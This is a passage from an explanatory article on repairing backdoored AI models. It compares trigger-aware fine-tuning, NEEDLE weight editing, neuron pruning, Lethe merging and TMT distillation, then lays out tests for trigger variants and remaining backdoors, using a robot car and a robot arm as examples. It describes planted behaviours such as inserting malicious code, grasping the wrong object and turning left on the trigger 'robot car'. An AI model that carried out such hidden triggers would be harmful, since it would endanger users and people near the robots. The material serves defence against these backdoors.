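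The backdoor in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, which makes a simulated arm handle the wrong object, also survived clean fine-tuning. After 5,000 steps, its success rate had fallen from 86.4% to 73.4%. The robot's success at its normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so the backdoor probably succeeded less often partly because the robot performed worse overall.

### Using the known trigger in a repair

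A team that knows the trigger can put it into ordinary requests and train the model to give the normal answers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared this with plain fine-tuning on two text models of about four billion parameters, testing six backdoors in each. Before any repair, the triggers worked about 99% of the time. After plain fine-tuning, they still worked 69% of the time on average in one model and 65% in the other. Fine-tuning with the trigger included brought both averages down to about 29%.

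That 29% combines very different results. At most 1% remained when the planted behaviour was an insult or a refusal, but between 84% and 91.5% remained when it was a line of malicious code. This is probably because the repair examples were general instructions, while the code backdoors acted on programming requests. For the robot car, the examples should therefore be driving requests that contain "robot car", paired with the correct commands.

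Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without further training. It records the model's average activations with and without the trigger and treats the difference as the direction of the backdoor. If b is that direction, scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix through which a layer writes its output, the basic edit is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

The edited matrix can no longer write anything along b. In one test, however, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 14 percentage points after this basic edit, because b overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse. NEEDLE protects four of these directions, which cut the increase to 5.8 points. Across all six backdoors, NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate to 1.7% in one model and 5% in the other, with less than 1% loss of general ability.

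NEEDLE did worst when the planted behaviour was a refusal, leaving up to 15.5%, because it had to remove one kind of refusal and keep another. The robot car could pose the same problem. Its planted behaviour is a left turn, and an edit that weakens left turns in general would damage its normal driving.

### Weakening the neurons behind a backdoor

Critical-neuron pruning, published in July 2026, makes a narrower change. It first searches for strings that act like the trigger, so the team doesn't need the attacker's original. It then compares each neuron's average activation on triggered requests, A_trig, with its average on normal ones, A_normal. If both are positive, the neuron counts as critical when

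A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

A second rule flags some neurons whose activation changes sign. With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 5 passes both tests, because the increase is 3 and the relative increase is 1.5. The method then multiplies that neuron's weights by a small factor, such as 0.1, instead of deleting them.

This method reduced the average attack success rate from 65.2% to 2.9% across five language models and four kinds of backdoor. It changed about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks. It worked less well on Llama-2-7B, where the attack success rate was still 9.4%. These backdoors made chatbots answer harmful requests, so the figures may not apply to models that output joint positions.

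### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, start from the original pretrained model and train a clean version on about a tenth of the normal data. They then blend its weights with those of the poisoned model. The simplest blend is an average,

θ_merged = t · θ_clean + (1 − t) · θ_poisoned

where t sets the share of the clean model. Lethe normally uses a curved version of this formula, and it also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt. It doesn't need to know the trigger.

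For one Llama-2 backdoor that required several trigger words together, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 3.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 100%. Most of the drop came from blending, which lowered the rate to 12.9% by itself, while the definitions alone lowered it only to 98.2%. The worst result in the main tests was for a chat backdoor in another model, whose success rate fell from 75% to 16%. Preparing the clean model took 20 to 35 minutes, compared with more than 150 minutes for full fine-tuning.

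Lethe needs a clean ancestor with the same architecture, so it can't help if the only available base model is poisoned. It also makes little sense for the robot car, because once the team has trained a clean adapter for the blend, it could use that adapter without the poisoned weights. Blending makes more sense when the poisoned model has learned something valuable that would take a lot of resources to teach again. Chen and colleagues tested Lethe only on text models, and averaging two robot policies might produce movements that neither policy would make.

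### Teaching a robot model to ignore its trigger

The repair in *TMT* was designed for VLAs and needs no separate clean model. It relies on the poisoned model still behaving well when the trigger is absent. One frozen copy acts as the teacher, and a second copy, the student, learns from it:

1. The teacher looks at a normal scene and chooses its actions.
2. The software carries out those actions in two copies of the scene, one normal and one with the trigger.
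3. The student learns to choose the teacher's normal actions in both.

If o is the normal observation and õ the same moment with the trigger present, training minimises the average of

‖π_student(o) − π_teacher(o)‖² + ‖π_student(õ) − π_teacher(o)‖²

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second replaces the planted behaviour with normal behaviour. The researchers tested this on three backdoors in ten simulated tasks.

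| Backdoor | Success without the trigger, before and after repair | Success with the trigger, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0%, then 91.8% | 0%, then 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0%, then 94.6% | 0.4%, then 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0%, then 94.4% | 0%, then 95.5% |

The researchers call these results preliminary. The method also requires examples of the trigger. Matching scenes are much easier to make in a simulator than on a workbench, where someone would have to repeat each movement with and without the object.

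A trigger word is far simpler. The arm's owner could take recorded images, ask the poisoned SmolVLA model for its actions on the ordinary instruction, and train the student to give the same actions when the trigger word is added. Both models should start from the same random numbers. The arm doesn't have to move until the final tests. This adaptation is untested, but it uses only data the owner already has.

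### Deciding whether a repair has worked

The first test uses the known trigger. To be 95% confident that the attack success rate is below 1%, the team needs 299 triggered requests in a row without a wrong action. For the car, a script can compare the commands with the requests in a few minutes, without any driving.

The next test uses variants of the trigger, because a repair that blocks only the full word could leave its fragments active. In the pruning study, the trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of 50 requests to a poisoned Llama-2 model before repair, "Magic" worked on 36% and "gic" on 32%. The car's team should try "robot vehicle", "robotcar" and misspellings in different parts of the sentence. For a trigger object, the variants are other colours, sizes and positions.

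These tests should count every wrong action, not just the original one. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a repair for unknown backdoors in an agent that uses software tools. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to overwrite the first. This alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the old trigger survived but set off the new behaviour, so a test for the old behaviour alone would have missed it. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed almost all the surviving backdoors.

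Testing normal tasks takes more trials than people may expect. The SO-101 arm succeeds in about half its ordinary attempts, so the owner needs about 400 attempts with the repaired model and 400 with a comparison model to have a good chance of noticing a drop of ten percentage points. At up to 30 seconds each, these 800 attempts take under seven hours of arm time. The owner should report results separately for each task and include ordinary left turns in the car's tests.

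Other triggers may remain even after all of these tests. Huang and colleagues also planted two to four backdoors in the same model and trained it to ignore one of them. This reduced the attack success rate of the others to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases, but in the other eight it stayed at 5% or higher. Someone who planted one trigger may have planted more, so the team should scan the repaired model again and keep its runtime monitor on.

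The repaired model is a new artifact, so it needs its own hash, signature and provenance record, which should name the poisoned model it came from. One car can then run it at low speed in an empty area before the other 39 do. If a second hidden trigger could injure someone, the team should treat the repair as temporary and replace the model with one retrained from clean data.
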